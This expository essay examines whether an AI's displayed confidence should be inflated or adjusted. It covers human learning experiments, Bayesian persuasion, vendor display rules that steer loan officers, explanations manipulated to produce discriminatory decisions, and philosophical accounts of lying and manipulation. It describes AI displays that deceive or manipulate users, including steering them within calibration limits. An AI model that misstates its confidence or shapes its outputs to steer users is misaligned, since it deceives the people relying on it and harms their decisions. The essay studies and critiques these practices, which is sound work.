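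At the end, the researchers told both groups about the agent's true incentive. People who had seen its tactics during the study still rated its advice lower than those who had just found out. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups. If people reacted similarly to discovering an inflated confidence, the designer's competitors would also lose some trust.

That comparison may be too harsh on an adjusted display, because the agent was working against the people it advised, while a designer might inflate a number to help users who neglect good advice. But people in the Singapore experiment lost trust over a flaw that nobody had intended, and users could well lose more if they learned that a designer had chosen it.

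A direct test would show everyone the same inflated confidence numbers, let them discover that the AI was right less often than the numbers implied, and vary only the explanation. Some participants would hear that the model was overconfident, some that the designers had raised the numbers to help users, and some that the vendor had raised them to increase sales. Comparing how often each group then accepted the AI's right answers would show whether people lose less trust when the designers meant well.

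## Do users learn to undo the adjustment?

People who see the right answer after every question can learn within minutes to correct for an AI whose displayed confidence is too high or too low. If they do, a designer who inflates the confidence to get people to rely on the AI more will soon lose the benefit. The best evidence comes from Li and Steyvers's 2026 coloured-dots experiment, which also produced the log-odds curve for how people interpret displayed confidence.

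### Fifty rounds with feedback

The 200 participants each judged 50 of the AI's answers and got feedback after each one. They earned one cent per correct judgment, and half of them finished in nine minutes or less. Each person saw only one of four kinds of confidence. The AI was right half the time in every group, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have scored 50%.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
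|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher for wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

In the first ten rounds, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. The overconfidence put them seven points behind the standard group at the start, but they had caught up by the end.

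Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who scored 60% or less over the last 20 rounds as a non-learner, which included 44% of the reversed group and under 15% of each other group. The non-learners had mostly stopped responding to the number, while the learners had inverted it. Designers are unlikely to reverse the scale on purpose, but the result suggests that people can shift or stretch a scale in their heads far more easily than they can invert it.

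### How the learning rule works

Li and Steyvers let the curve's baseline trust and sensitivity change after every round, using a standard rule from research on learning by trial and error:

surprise = outcome − perceived probability

new baseline trust = old baseline trust + rate × surprise

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + rate × surprise × log-odds of displayed confidence

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Baseline trust and sensitivity each have their own learning rates, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. In the overconfident group, the rates for baseline trust were 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. The rates for sensitivity were 0.05 after a wrong answer and 0.55 after a right one.

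A person with the average starting values has a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. She sees an answer marked 70%, which has log-odds of 0.85, and so perceives a 77% chance that the AI is right. The answer is wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.77 = −0.77. Her baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.35, to 0.25. Her sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.03, to 0.66. The next time she sees 70%, she will perceive a 69% chance.

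A right answer with a high confidence mostly raises sensitivity instead. Over 50 rounds the group's average baseline trust fell to −1.9 and its sensitivity rose to about 2.8. Here is what those averages imply, next to how often the overconfident AI was really right (worked out from the distributions that generated its confidence):

| Displayed confidence | Perceived at the start | Perceived after 50 rounds | AI actually right |
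|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | nearly 100% |

People still trusted a displayed 70% too much, but their reading had moved a long way in the right direction.

### Why this was easy to learn

The last column also shows how favourable the design was to learning. Participants only had to discover that answers marked 80% or more were right and the rest were mostly wrong. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the confidence alone. Real systems rarely separate right and wrong answers so cleanly, and people learn more slowly when clear cases are rarer. Participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's.

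Even the "standard" AI was not calibrated in the usual sense, since answers it marked 60% were right about 96% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people can find a new cut-off on a distorted scale, but it doesn't compare an adjusted display with a calibrated one.

People did much worse in a harder task. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 46 people estimate the direction in which dots were moving. Seven artificial advisers gave advice in turn, each for 54 rounds, with feedback after every round. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 points more confident. Participants averaged 69% confidence and 46% accuracy, so this adviser was far too confident.

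They marked its confidence down, but by only about 40% as much as the researchers' model of an ideal decision-maker would have. A second group of 43 people read a description of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence before starting. They still didn't fully correct for the overconfidence, and they used the advice no better overall than the first group.

This under-correction did little harm. With the overconfident adviser, the first group's final accuracy was three points below the ideal, which was not a significant difference. One possible reason is that people gave every adviser too little weight, and being swayed by confidence partly made up for it. An inflated display relies on the same effect, which persisted through 54 rounds of feedback.

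People may also judge the adviser as a whole instead of correcting its stated confidence. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* tested whether people choosing between two advisers would rely on each one's chance of being right, given its stated confidence and record. The data did not support this. More confident advisers had more influence, but only if they were also calibrated. An AI that people catch exaggerating its confidence could therefore lose influence even where its advice is good, much as trust fell after confident errors in the betting game.

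### Exaggerating to people who have learned

Suppose users do learn to undo the adjustment fully. A person who is 75% sure of her own answer follows the AI only if it seems at least 10 points more confident than she is. The AI's calibrated estimate is 80%, so she would ignore its advice if she saw that number. The designer doubles the log-odds of every estimate, which squares the odds. Odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so the display shows 94%, and at first she follows the advice.

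With feedback, she discovers that answers marked 94% are right 80% of the time. She learns to halve the log-odds in her head, reads 94% as 80%, and ignores the advice again. To move her a second time, the designer has to double the log-odds once more:

| Display rule | A calibrated 80% appears as | What she takes it to mean at first | What she takes it to mean after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
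| Log-odds × 2 | 94% | 94% | 80% |
| Log-odds × 4 | 99.6% | 94% | 80% |
| Log-odds × 8 | 99.998% | 94% | 80% |

Each new exaggeration produces the same temporary gain. If the designer goes back to showing the model's own estimates after the second doubling, the user will at first keep dividing the log-odds by four and read a true 80% as 59%. She would then be less willing to follow the AI than if the designer had never adjusted the display.

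The argument applies only to displays that leave people with a false belief. Under the learning rule, people stop adjusting, on average, when what they perceive matches what happens. Suppose a new user misreads an accurate 80% as 67%, so the designer displays 94%, which she reads as 80%. Feedback then confirms her reading, so she has nothing to unlearn. But feedback would also have taught her to read an accurate 80% correctly, so the correction mainly helps beginners and people who never find out whether the AI was right. The recomputed, human-aligned confidence is stable because its numbers already match the outcomes.

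### When learning can't bring the information back

A user can mentally reverse any rule that gives each calibrated estimate its own displayed number. If several estimates end up as the same number, no amount of experience will separate them. This happens sooner than one might expect when a display uses whole percentages and stops at 99%:

| Calibrated estimate | Log-odds × 2 | Log-odds × 4 |
|---|---|---|
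| 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 95% | 99% | 99% |

Suppose a loan officer earns $30 on each loan that is repaid and loses $170 on each default, so lending is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 85%. She has 100 applicants with a calibrated 80% chance of repayment and 100 with a calibrated 90%. If she sees these estimates, she lends to the second group and makes 90 × $30 − 10 × $170 = $1,000. If the log-odds are multiplied by four, she sees 99% for all 200 applicants. Experience will teach her that 99% means 85% on average, but she still can't tell the two groups apart, and she makes nothing whether she lends to everyone or no one.

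The loss is worst in the confident cases, where people are most inclined to act without checking. Capping the prospect-theory correction at the top of the scale would merge confident cases in the same way, and the 2022 painting trial merged every case by showing a constant 97%.

### Where an adjustment would last

Most people who use an AI don't find out the correct answer seconds later. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science and reasoning questions with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the first four questions, the model was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given confidently.

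Students who had received feedback were persuaded 67% of the time by the model with the perfect record and 21% of the time by the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference. The model displayed no confidence score, and five questions gave students little experience with it. Still, people who don't notice that an adviser has been wrong every time are unlikely to notice that a displayed 80% means 70%.

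Knowing the subject gives people some protection. On the first question of the first two experiments, where students had been very sure of their answers, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. That difference disappeared on questions they were unsure about, which are the ones people usually take to an AI. Without feedback, people may also judge accuracy by agreement. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that people who got no feedback rated advisers as more trustworthy the more often the advisers agreed with them, regardless of the advisers' accuracy.

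Jones and colleagues describe uses in which feedback is poor. The results of financial, dietary and career advice arrive late. A job application or business plan can fail for many reasons besides the AI. Historical, political and interpersonal questions may never get a settled answer. Inflated confidence could persist for years in such uses, along with any mistakes it causes.

Feedback can also be one-sided. The loan officer sees outcomes only for the applicants she accepts, so she could easily learn to correct for exaggerated chances of repayment but go on believing exaggerated chances of default for her whole career.

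Even with good feedback, learning takes repetition. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 rounds in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, saw whether it was right, and then reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of rounds, the report did not change. People may have changed their minds slightly without reporting it. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. Mildly inflated confidence, which produces few big surprises, should therefore mislead users for longer than heavily inflated confidence.

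Someone who asks an AI about tax once a year is unlikely to get 50 rounds of practice, and the display may change before then. Li and Steyvers kept each participant's AI fixed, but a company can change its model or display rule with any update. Users then have to start learning again, and may not know that anything has changed.

People also switch between systems. Someone who has learned to halve the log-odds of one chatbot's confidence, and does the same with a calibrated one, will read its 80% as 67%. Nobody seems to have tested whether people carry over a correction this specific, but *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. A company that inflates its chatbot's confidence could therefore make its competitors' calibrated confidence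 less useful.

An adjustment would last longest on questions that nobody ever settles, because users get no feedback that would teach them to undo it. Those questions are also a bad place to try one, because the designer gets no feedback either. Without the right answers, the designer can't calibrate the estimate that the adjustment starts from or check that people decide better with the new number.

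## What if the party that sets the display has interests of its own?

The arguments for adjusting an AI's confidence assume that the designer wants what the user wants, but a vendor who earns a fee on every loan has different interests. A central result in the economic theory of such advisers is that they can steer people without ever stating a false probability.

### Steering with true statements

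Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to decide each case correctly. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads her to convict 30 defendants. The prosecutor does best with a cruder one, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones:

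| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | acquit |

The judge now convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She isn't making a mistake. When the result points to guilt, convicting is as likely to be right as acquitting. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers when the odds are even. A real prosecutor could aim for 51%.)

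The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

An AI that displayed "50% likely to be guilty" and "0% likely to be guilty" for these two groups would be perfectly calibrated. So would one that told the judge everything by displaying 100% for the guilty and 0% for the innocent. But the second AI would have an AUC of 1, while the first, which groups cases as the prosecutor would, would have an AUC of 0.79. That looks respectable to anyone who doesn't know that the AI could have done better.

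The only limit the judge's rationality places on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. Here she ends up at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the other 40%, which averages 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some investigation can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition. They also show that the sender gains whenever the receiver wouldn't already do what the sender wants and a slight change in the receiver's belief wouldn't change her decision. The judge acquits at 30% and would also acquit at 25% or 0%, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the investigation lowers the judge's belief.

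### A budget for exaggeration

The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose an AI's estimates divide 400 applicants into four groups of 100, whose chances of repaying are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. A loan officer earns $20 on each loan that is repaid and loses $80 on each default, so she lends when the display shows 80% or more. If the software shows her all four estimates, she lends only to the 90% group and earns 90 × $20 − 10 × $80 = $1,000.

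The vendor would rather display 80% for the top two groups together. Of these 200 applicants, 160 repay, so the 80% is calibrated. The officer makes twice as many loans and earns 160 × $20 − 40 × $80 = $0.

Feng and Tang study a sender that may also state somewhat wrong probabilities. In their model, the sender knows the true chance for each kind of case and shows the user a number. The user knows nothing else about the case, takes the number at face value and chooses the best action for that probability. The sender picks the display rule that best serves its own interests, as long as the expected calibration error (ECE) stays within a fixed limit.

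When the user faces a yes-or-no choice and the sender always wants a yes, the best rule is simple. The sender starts with the most promising cases, displays exactly the user's cut-off for all of them, and adds less promising ones until the budget runs out. Everyone else gets an accurate number. Each group uses up this much of the budget:

share of all cases × (cut-off − true chance)

For the four groups of applicants, from the most promising down, this amount is −0.025, 0.025, 0.075 and 0.125. The first two cancel out because the officer sees the same 80% for both, so the vendor can merge them without any calibration error. A budget of 0.03 is then enough for 0.03 ÷ 0.075 = 40% of the third group. The software displays 80% for 40 of these applicants, picked at random, and 50% for the other 60, whose records are just as good.

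| Display | Loans | Loans repaid | Officer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate estimates | 100 | 90% | $1,000 |
| Vendor's best, no calibration error | 200 | 80% | $0 |
| Vendor's best, ECE up to 0.03 | 240 | 75% | −$1,200 |
| Vendor's best, ECE up to 0.075 | 300 | 70% | −$3,000 |
| Vendor's best, ECE up to 0.20 | 400 | 60% | −$8,000 |

Vodrahalli and colleagues regarded advice with an ECE of 0.074 as roughly calibrated. Here, almost the same error triples the officer's lending and turns her profit into a loss. An ECE that would be harmless as random noise can do a lot of damage when someone concentrates the error on cases near a user's cut-off.

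Feng and Tang also describe the best display for more complicated choices, provided that the sender's payoff depends only on what the user does. Displayed numbers above an upper cut-off are too high, those below a lower cut-off are too low, and those in between are accurate. The loan vendor has no reason to understate confidence, so only the top of its scale is distorted. A vendor who earned a fee whenever the officer decided without a manual review would want to push high numbers up and low numbers down.

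Feng and Tang prove that the sender can always build such a display in two steps, by grouping cases so that the numbers are calibrated and then changing some of the numbers. With the budget of 0.03, the vendor forms a group of 240 applicants with a calibrated 75% and raises the number to 80%. The sender adds error where each unit raises its payoff the most, so every distorted number yields the same extra payoff per unit of error. They also give an efficient algorithm for computing the best display, so a vendor with good data could do the calculation without difficulty.

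They point out that neural networks often exaggerate at the extremes in the same way, and suggest that their theory explains this if the training objective is treated as the sender's payoff. That is a stretch, as they partly acknowledge, because a training objective usually depends on the outcome and their theorem assumes a payoff that doesn't.

A tighter limit on calibration error doesn't always help the user. Feng and Tang construct an example in which the user does better when the sender is allowed some calibration error than when it must be perfectly calibrated. They also warn that users may stop taking the numbers at face value if the error gets too large.

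### Predictions that are right for each decision

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, put a different limit on the sender. They require the predictions to be unbiased given what each user does in response:

average of (outcome − prediction) = 0, over all the cases in which the user takes a given action

The vendor's display with an ECE of 0.03 fails this test because the officer lends to 240 applicants for whom the software displays 80%, and only 75% of them repay. To pass, the vendor has to go back to 200 loans.

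A user who acts on decision-calibrated predictions can't gain by systematically swapping one action for another, which is the guarantee ordinary calibration gives every user. If the predictions are slightly biased, her possible gain from swapping is at most proportional to the bias and to the number of actions available to her.

This requirement is weaker than ordinary calibration. Suppose the software displays 95% for 100 applicants, of whom 85 repay, and 80% for another 100, of whom 90 repay. Both numbers are wrong, but their average of 87.5% matches the overall repayment rate. The officer with the 80% cut-off lends to all 200 and has nothing to regret. A more cautious colleague with a 90% cut-off lends only to the first group and loses money. Designers therefore need to know which users they are protecting, because the guarantee covers only those whose decisions they took into account.

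The sender still chooses the predictions that suit it best among those that pass the test, and the vendor's merged 80% passes. The officer avoids a loss but forgoes the $1,000 she would have earned from the separate estimates.

Tang and colleagues mainly aim to make persuasion practical. Feng and Tang's sender knows the true chance for every kind of case, which is unrealistic when each case has hundreds of features. The new algorithm learns from past cases instead, and the number of past cases it needs doesn't grow with the number of possible kinds of case. With a single user, the sender does nearly as well as one who knew all the true probabilities and had the same prediction rules to choose from. The method also extends to users who respond with some randomness, as real people do. Tang and colleagues give public-spirited examples, such as a government that uses climate forecasts to steer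 farmers towards a more diverse mix of crops, but the mathematics is the same for a sender with worse aims.

### What calibration does and doesn't protect

If users know nothing else about a case, their best policy is to act on a perfectly calibrated number, but they may gain nothing by doing so. The judge and the loan officer do no better using the sender's calibrated display than ignoring it.

Small errors do limited harm. Feng and Tang cite a result by Hu and Wu that, when payoffs run from 0 to 1, correcting the numbers can raise a user's average payoff by at most twice the ECE. The officer's payoffs span $100, so an ECE of 0.03 can cost her at most $6 per applicant, or $2,400 for all 400. Her actual loss is $1,200, because she would have refused everyone if she had known that 80% meant 75%.

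That limit covers only the harm from believing wrong numbers, not the harm from information the sender withholds. Withholding information cost the officer $1,000 before the vendor had exaggerated anything. A calibration audit can't detect this loss because the merged display's ECE is exactly zero.

Multicalibration, which requires calibration within groups of cases, offers more protection. If homeowners made up the 90% group and renters the 70% group, displaying 80% for both would fail the test for each. Feng and Tang list this stricter requirement as an extension for future work. However, it can only expose groupings that follow features the auditor has recorded, and the vendor may know about others.

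### The rain that was forecast too often

Some weather forecasters have had reasons to display probabilities that differ from their own estimates. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts with what happened at 42 places in the United States. It rained on only 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

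Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel's software caused the error. Its forecasters changed the description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probability directly. A program then made the smallest change to the probability that would fit the new description. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent.

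Nate Silver's magazine article *The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (2012) gives a commercial explanation. Viewers don't mind when a forecast of rain turns into a nice day, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Bruce Rose, who had explained the software to Bickel and Kim and was by then a former vice president of the channel, said that unbiased forecasts would probably get the company into trouble.

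Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us* adds a kinder motive, saying that forecasters raise a 10% chance of rain to 20% because nobody pays attention to 10%. This resembles the argument for inflating an AI's confidence so that people will heed good advice. A 20% forecast could therefore come from clumsy software, a wish to avoid blame or a wish to help, and we can't tell which from the rainfall records. The overstatement was larger from April to September, when the average same-day forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time. That fits the story about picnics, but the forecasts were also only about half as skilful in those months.

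A later study, Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), found much less bias in almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The Weather Channel overstated the average chance of rain one day ahead and eight or nine days ahead, but understated it three to seven days ahead. In regional tables from the same data, its 20% forecasts came true between 14% (*TWC East North Central*) and 18% (*TWC Central*) of the time. These figures exclude same-day forecasts, which had the 5.5% rate, so they don't show that the channel had fixed the problem.

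The government's National Weather Service sells nothing to viewers, but its forecasts were biased too. They understated the chance of rain, partly because its website usually left out small chances and the researchers counted each blank as 0%. A biased display is therefore weak evidence of a selfish motive.

Another of the channel's habits is better evidence of deliberate adjustment. Bickel and colleagues report that it intentionally avoided displaying 50% because it believed viewers would take this to mean that the forecasters didn't know. They conclude that the policy made the forecasts worse. In the table *TWC Southeast*, it rained after 66% of the forecasts marked 50% but only 48% of those marked 60%, so a viewer who chose the day with the lower number was more likely to get rain.

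### Behaviour models with a different goal

Weather forecasters had to guess how viewers would react to a number, but a company with a model of user behaviour can calculate the likely reaction. Vodrahalli and colleagues searched for the display that gave simulated users the best score for accurate, confident answers. A vendor could run the same search to maximise its fees instead.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried both kinds of goal on the explanations that accompany an AI's advice. These explanations score each feature of a case, such as a person's age or occupation, by how far it pushed the AI towards its answer. Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to advice and explanations on four tasks: predicting incomes, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting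 toxic text. For each task, they then trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions. The networks were right between 65% and 79% of the time.

They then chose a decision they wanted people to make in each case. A program started from random feature scores and adjusted them until the network predicted that decision. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual answer, so an altered explanation could make the case for that answer look stronger or weaker but couldn't openly contradict it.

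To test harmful uses, Li and Yin set discriminatory targets: a high income for every man and a low one for every woman on the income task, and reoffending for Black defendants but not white defendants on the reoffending task. About 1,200 new participants saw either ordinary or altered explanations, with the same AI predictions for the same cases. The discriminatory explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair. Explanations altered to help people led to significantly better decisions on most of the tasks. In both cases, people generally noticed nothing odd about the altered explanations.

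The experiment altered only the explanations, so it doesn't show how much a self-interested vendor could influence people by changing the displayed confidence. Altered explanations may be harder to catch, though. An auditor can check a displayed 80% against how often the AI is right when it shows that number, but no outcome can contradict a claim that an applicant's occupation mattered more than her age. To check that claim, the auditor would have to rerun the explanation method on the AI itself, whereas Li and Yin didn't need access to the AI to alter its explanations.

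## Is it dishonest or manipulative to show a confidence the model does not hold?

Few people would defend a vendor who inflates a confidence number to earn more fees, but designers who inflate it for the user's benefit are harder to judge. Suppose medical software recommends a treatment, with a calibrated estimate of 80% that the recommendation is right. The designers know that doctors ignore much of the software's good advice, so they add 1 to the log-odds and display 92%.

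Vodrahalli and colleagues considered whether changing the AI's confidence misleads the user, and conceded that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user". They added that they wanted to show why designers should take human behaviour into account, not to propose a method for practical use. But misleading a person can mean lying to her, deceiving her or manipulating her, and these charges do not apply equally to the 92%.

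### Is the 92% a lie?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that you believe is false, with the intention that they believe it is true.

The 92% easily meets the first three conditions. Numbers are conventional signs, so displaying one makes a statement. People can lie to a general audience, as in a false advertisement, and they can lie through software. The designers believe the 92% is false, since their best estimate is 80%.

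The fourth condition depends on what the designers want the doctor to believe. If they want her to think the chance is 92%, they are lying. If they expect and want her to read 92% as 80%, they are not lying under this definition. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, which some philosophers call an "altruistic lie". A speaker who knows his listener distrusts him says something untrue so that she will believe something true. Despite the name, it is not a lie by the traditional definition.

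Other philosophers drop the fourth condition. Thomas Carson's test is whether the speaker guarantees, openly or implicitly, that the statement is true. A frightened witness who gives false testimony that he expects nobody to believe is still lying, because testimony in court carries that guarantee. A probability in medical software surely carries it too, so by Carson's definition the 92% is a lie whatever the designers hope the doctor will conclude. Two hardened negotiators who misstate their lowest price and expect each other to do so are not lying by this definition, since neither guarantees anything. Nor would an inflated display be a lie if every user knew it was inflated.

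### Does it deceive?

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception has to succeed. By the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a belief that you know or think is false. A true statement can do this. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before.

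Many philosophers also hold that nobody can deceive by accident, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief whether or not on purpose. The verdict on the 92% therefore depends both on what the designers intend and on how the doctor reads the number:

| Designers want her to believe | She believes | A lie, by the traditional definition? | Deception about the chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | yes | yes |
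| 92% | 80% | yes | no, the attempt failed |
| 80% | 80% | no | no |
| 80% | 92% | no | no, but it misleads her |

In every row, she may also believe that 92% is the AI's own estimate, which is false. Designers who count on her believing this deceive her about where the number came from, even if the chance she settles on is right.

Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone from learning a truth is deception. The loan vendor who displayed a calibrated 80% for two different groups of applicants kept the officer from learning how the groups differed, but she believed nothing false about the applicants as a whole. Anyone who thinks the vendor acted wrongly may need to call the wrong something other than deception.

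### Does it manipulate?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The 92% is covert, because nothing on the screen reveals the adjustment and the doctor could not easily discover it. It also targets a weakness, her tendency to discount advice or misread probabilities. The designers would say they are offsetting this weakness, not exploiting it, but a vendor using the same display could make the same defence. Whether the definition fits depends on what counts as exploiting.

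The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with a list of tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including exaggerating the advantages of the option you want someone to choose. It notes that this probably works best when the person believes she is getting objective advice, as a doctor using diagnostic software does.

Philosophers who treat manipulation as a kind of trickery disagree about whether it has to be bad for the person. Robert Noggle (1996) defines it as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, and a false belief falls short. On this definition, designers who get a doctor to believe the displayed 92% manipulate her, even if her patients do better. Anne Barnhill adds that the influence is typically not in the person's self-interest, which could exempt a display that helps.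 Massimo Renzo, by contrast, thinks that getting someone to do what she has good reason to do, but for the wrong reason, is manipulation. On his view, the designers manipulate the doctor even if the treatment is right, as long as she chooses it because of the 92%.

Michael Klenk faults manipulators for not caring whether their method of influence shows people any reason to do what the manipulators want. The procedure behind the 2022 display comes close to this indifference. A computer chose the curve that gave simulated people the best scores for their final answers, and no step checked what they would believe about the AI. But unlike most manipulators, Vodrahalli and colleagues did care whether people ended up right.

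### Three premises

The objection that the 92% display is dishonest has three premises: whoever displays 92% is asserting a probability, the designers do not believe that probability, and the doctor would object if she knew they did not believe it.

One could object to the first premise that a single recommendation is either right or wrong, so it has no probability for the display to misstate. According to the encyclopedia, a statement the speaker regards as neither true nor false can't be a lie. But "92%" also implies that recommendations marked 92% are right about 92% of the time, which anyone with the records can check. In this case they are right 80% of the time.

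Whether a displayed confidence is false also depends on its label. Recalibrating an overconfident 90% to an accurate 80% would make the display false if the label were "the network's raw score", but not if it were "chance that this answer is right". The second label is more sensible because it describes what people want to know, and hardly anyone thinks recalibration is dishonest. The claim that the display is false is much weaker for words and coloured bars. "High confidence" could fairly describe both 80% and 92%, so a designer who chooses it over "fairly confident" hasn't clearly asserted anything false.

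The second premise is true of the 92% by construction. It is less clearly true of a company that has never checked whether its AI's confidence scores match how often the AI is right. Such a company doesn't believe the scores are false, but it has no good reason to think they are true. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. On her account, a company that displays unchecked scores as probabilities isn't much better than one that inflates them.

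The third premise is untested. Some doctors would surely be angry, and others might be glad of the help. Under the traditional definition, their reaction makes no difference, because a lie the listener would have welcomed is still a lie. It does matter to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought that a lie must violate the listener's right to judge for herself, and that she can give up this right. So even if the third premise fails for some users, the first two still support the charge of dishonesty, but the wrong done to those users may be small or nonexistent.

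### "The message is what she ends up believing"

Translators don't render idioms word for word, because that would mislead. Similarly, if a model's estimate is 80% but a doctor takes a displayed 80% to mean 68%, displaying 80% gives her a false belief, while displaying 92% may give her a true one. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home." The words are untrue, but the visitor correctly understands that Madam doesn't want to see him.

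Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count knowingly letting someone acquire a false belief as deception. If they are right, designers who know that doctors read 80% as 68%, and still display 80% without explanation, are the ones who deceive.

This is a serious reply, but the comparison with the servant fails. As the encyclopedia notes, the servant must believe that the visitor understands "not at home" in the intended sense. Both of them know that convention, but no convention makes 92% mean 80%. A doctor who acts on 92% as if it were 80% doesn't know she is doing so, and if asked what the number meant, she would say 92%. The designers also can't be confident of the direction of her error, since one curve implied displaying about 91% to convey 80% and another implied about 76%.

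Readers also differ, so a correction that suits the average reader misinforms those who read numbers correctly. Suppose some loan officers read a displayed 92% as 80% and a displayed 80% as 68%, while others read both correctly. Each officer considers 100 applicants whose true chance of repaying is 80%. Some officers earn $50 on a repaid loan and lose $150 on a default, so they should lend when the chance of repayment is above 75%. Others earn $30 and lose $170, so they should lend when it is above 85%.

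| How the officer reads numbers | Should lend above | Profit if the display is 80% | Profit if the display is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 75% | $0 (refuses) | $1,000 (lends) |
| Too low | 85% | $0 (refuses) | $0 (refuses) |
| Correctly | 75% | $1,000 (lends) | $1,000 (lends) |
| Correctly | 85% | $0 (refuses) | −$1,000 (lends) |

The correction transfers money from an officer who understood the number to one who didn't. If the four kinds of officer are equally common, there is no overall gain. The officer who misunderstood the number has a real complaint about the plain display, which left her worse off than she needed to be. But correcting the display for her causes a loss to a colleague who had made no mistake.

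A separate correction for each person would avoid this. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that a designer who knew perfectly how someone uses advice could correct exactly for that person's biases, but that nobody can model an individual perfectly. The less accurate the model of the person, the more often designers will knowingly display a false number and still leave the user with a false belief.

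### "She decides better"

Another defence is that the practice is deceptive but helpful. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception intended to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that deception's bad name has led researchers to concentrate on stamping out the malicious kind and ignore the positive uses. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* contrasts their view with the designer Dieter Rams's guideline that a good product does not try to manipulate consumers with promises it cannot keep.

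The benevolent case for inflating confidence is strong in medicine. In the 2022 trials, inflated confidence made people a few percentage points more accurate, and across thousands of patients that gain would spare many people harm. The doctor wants the right diagnosis as much as the designers do. If the designers refuse to inflate the number, they avoid deceiving the doctor, but more patients are harmed. Most people also accept some deception for a good enough purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and very few people would call this wrong on balance.

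The 92% differs, however, from everyday examples of harmless deception in software, because a confidence display exists to help people make decisions. A progress bar may move smoothly while the work behind it proceeds in jumps, but the user won't base any decision on her false belief about the last ten seconds.

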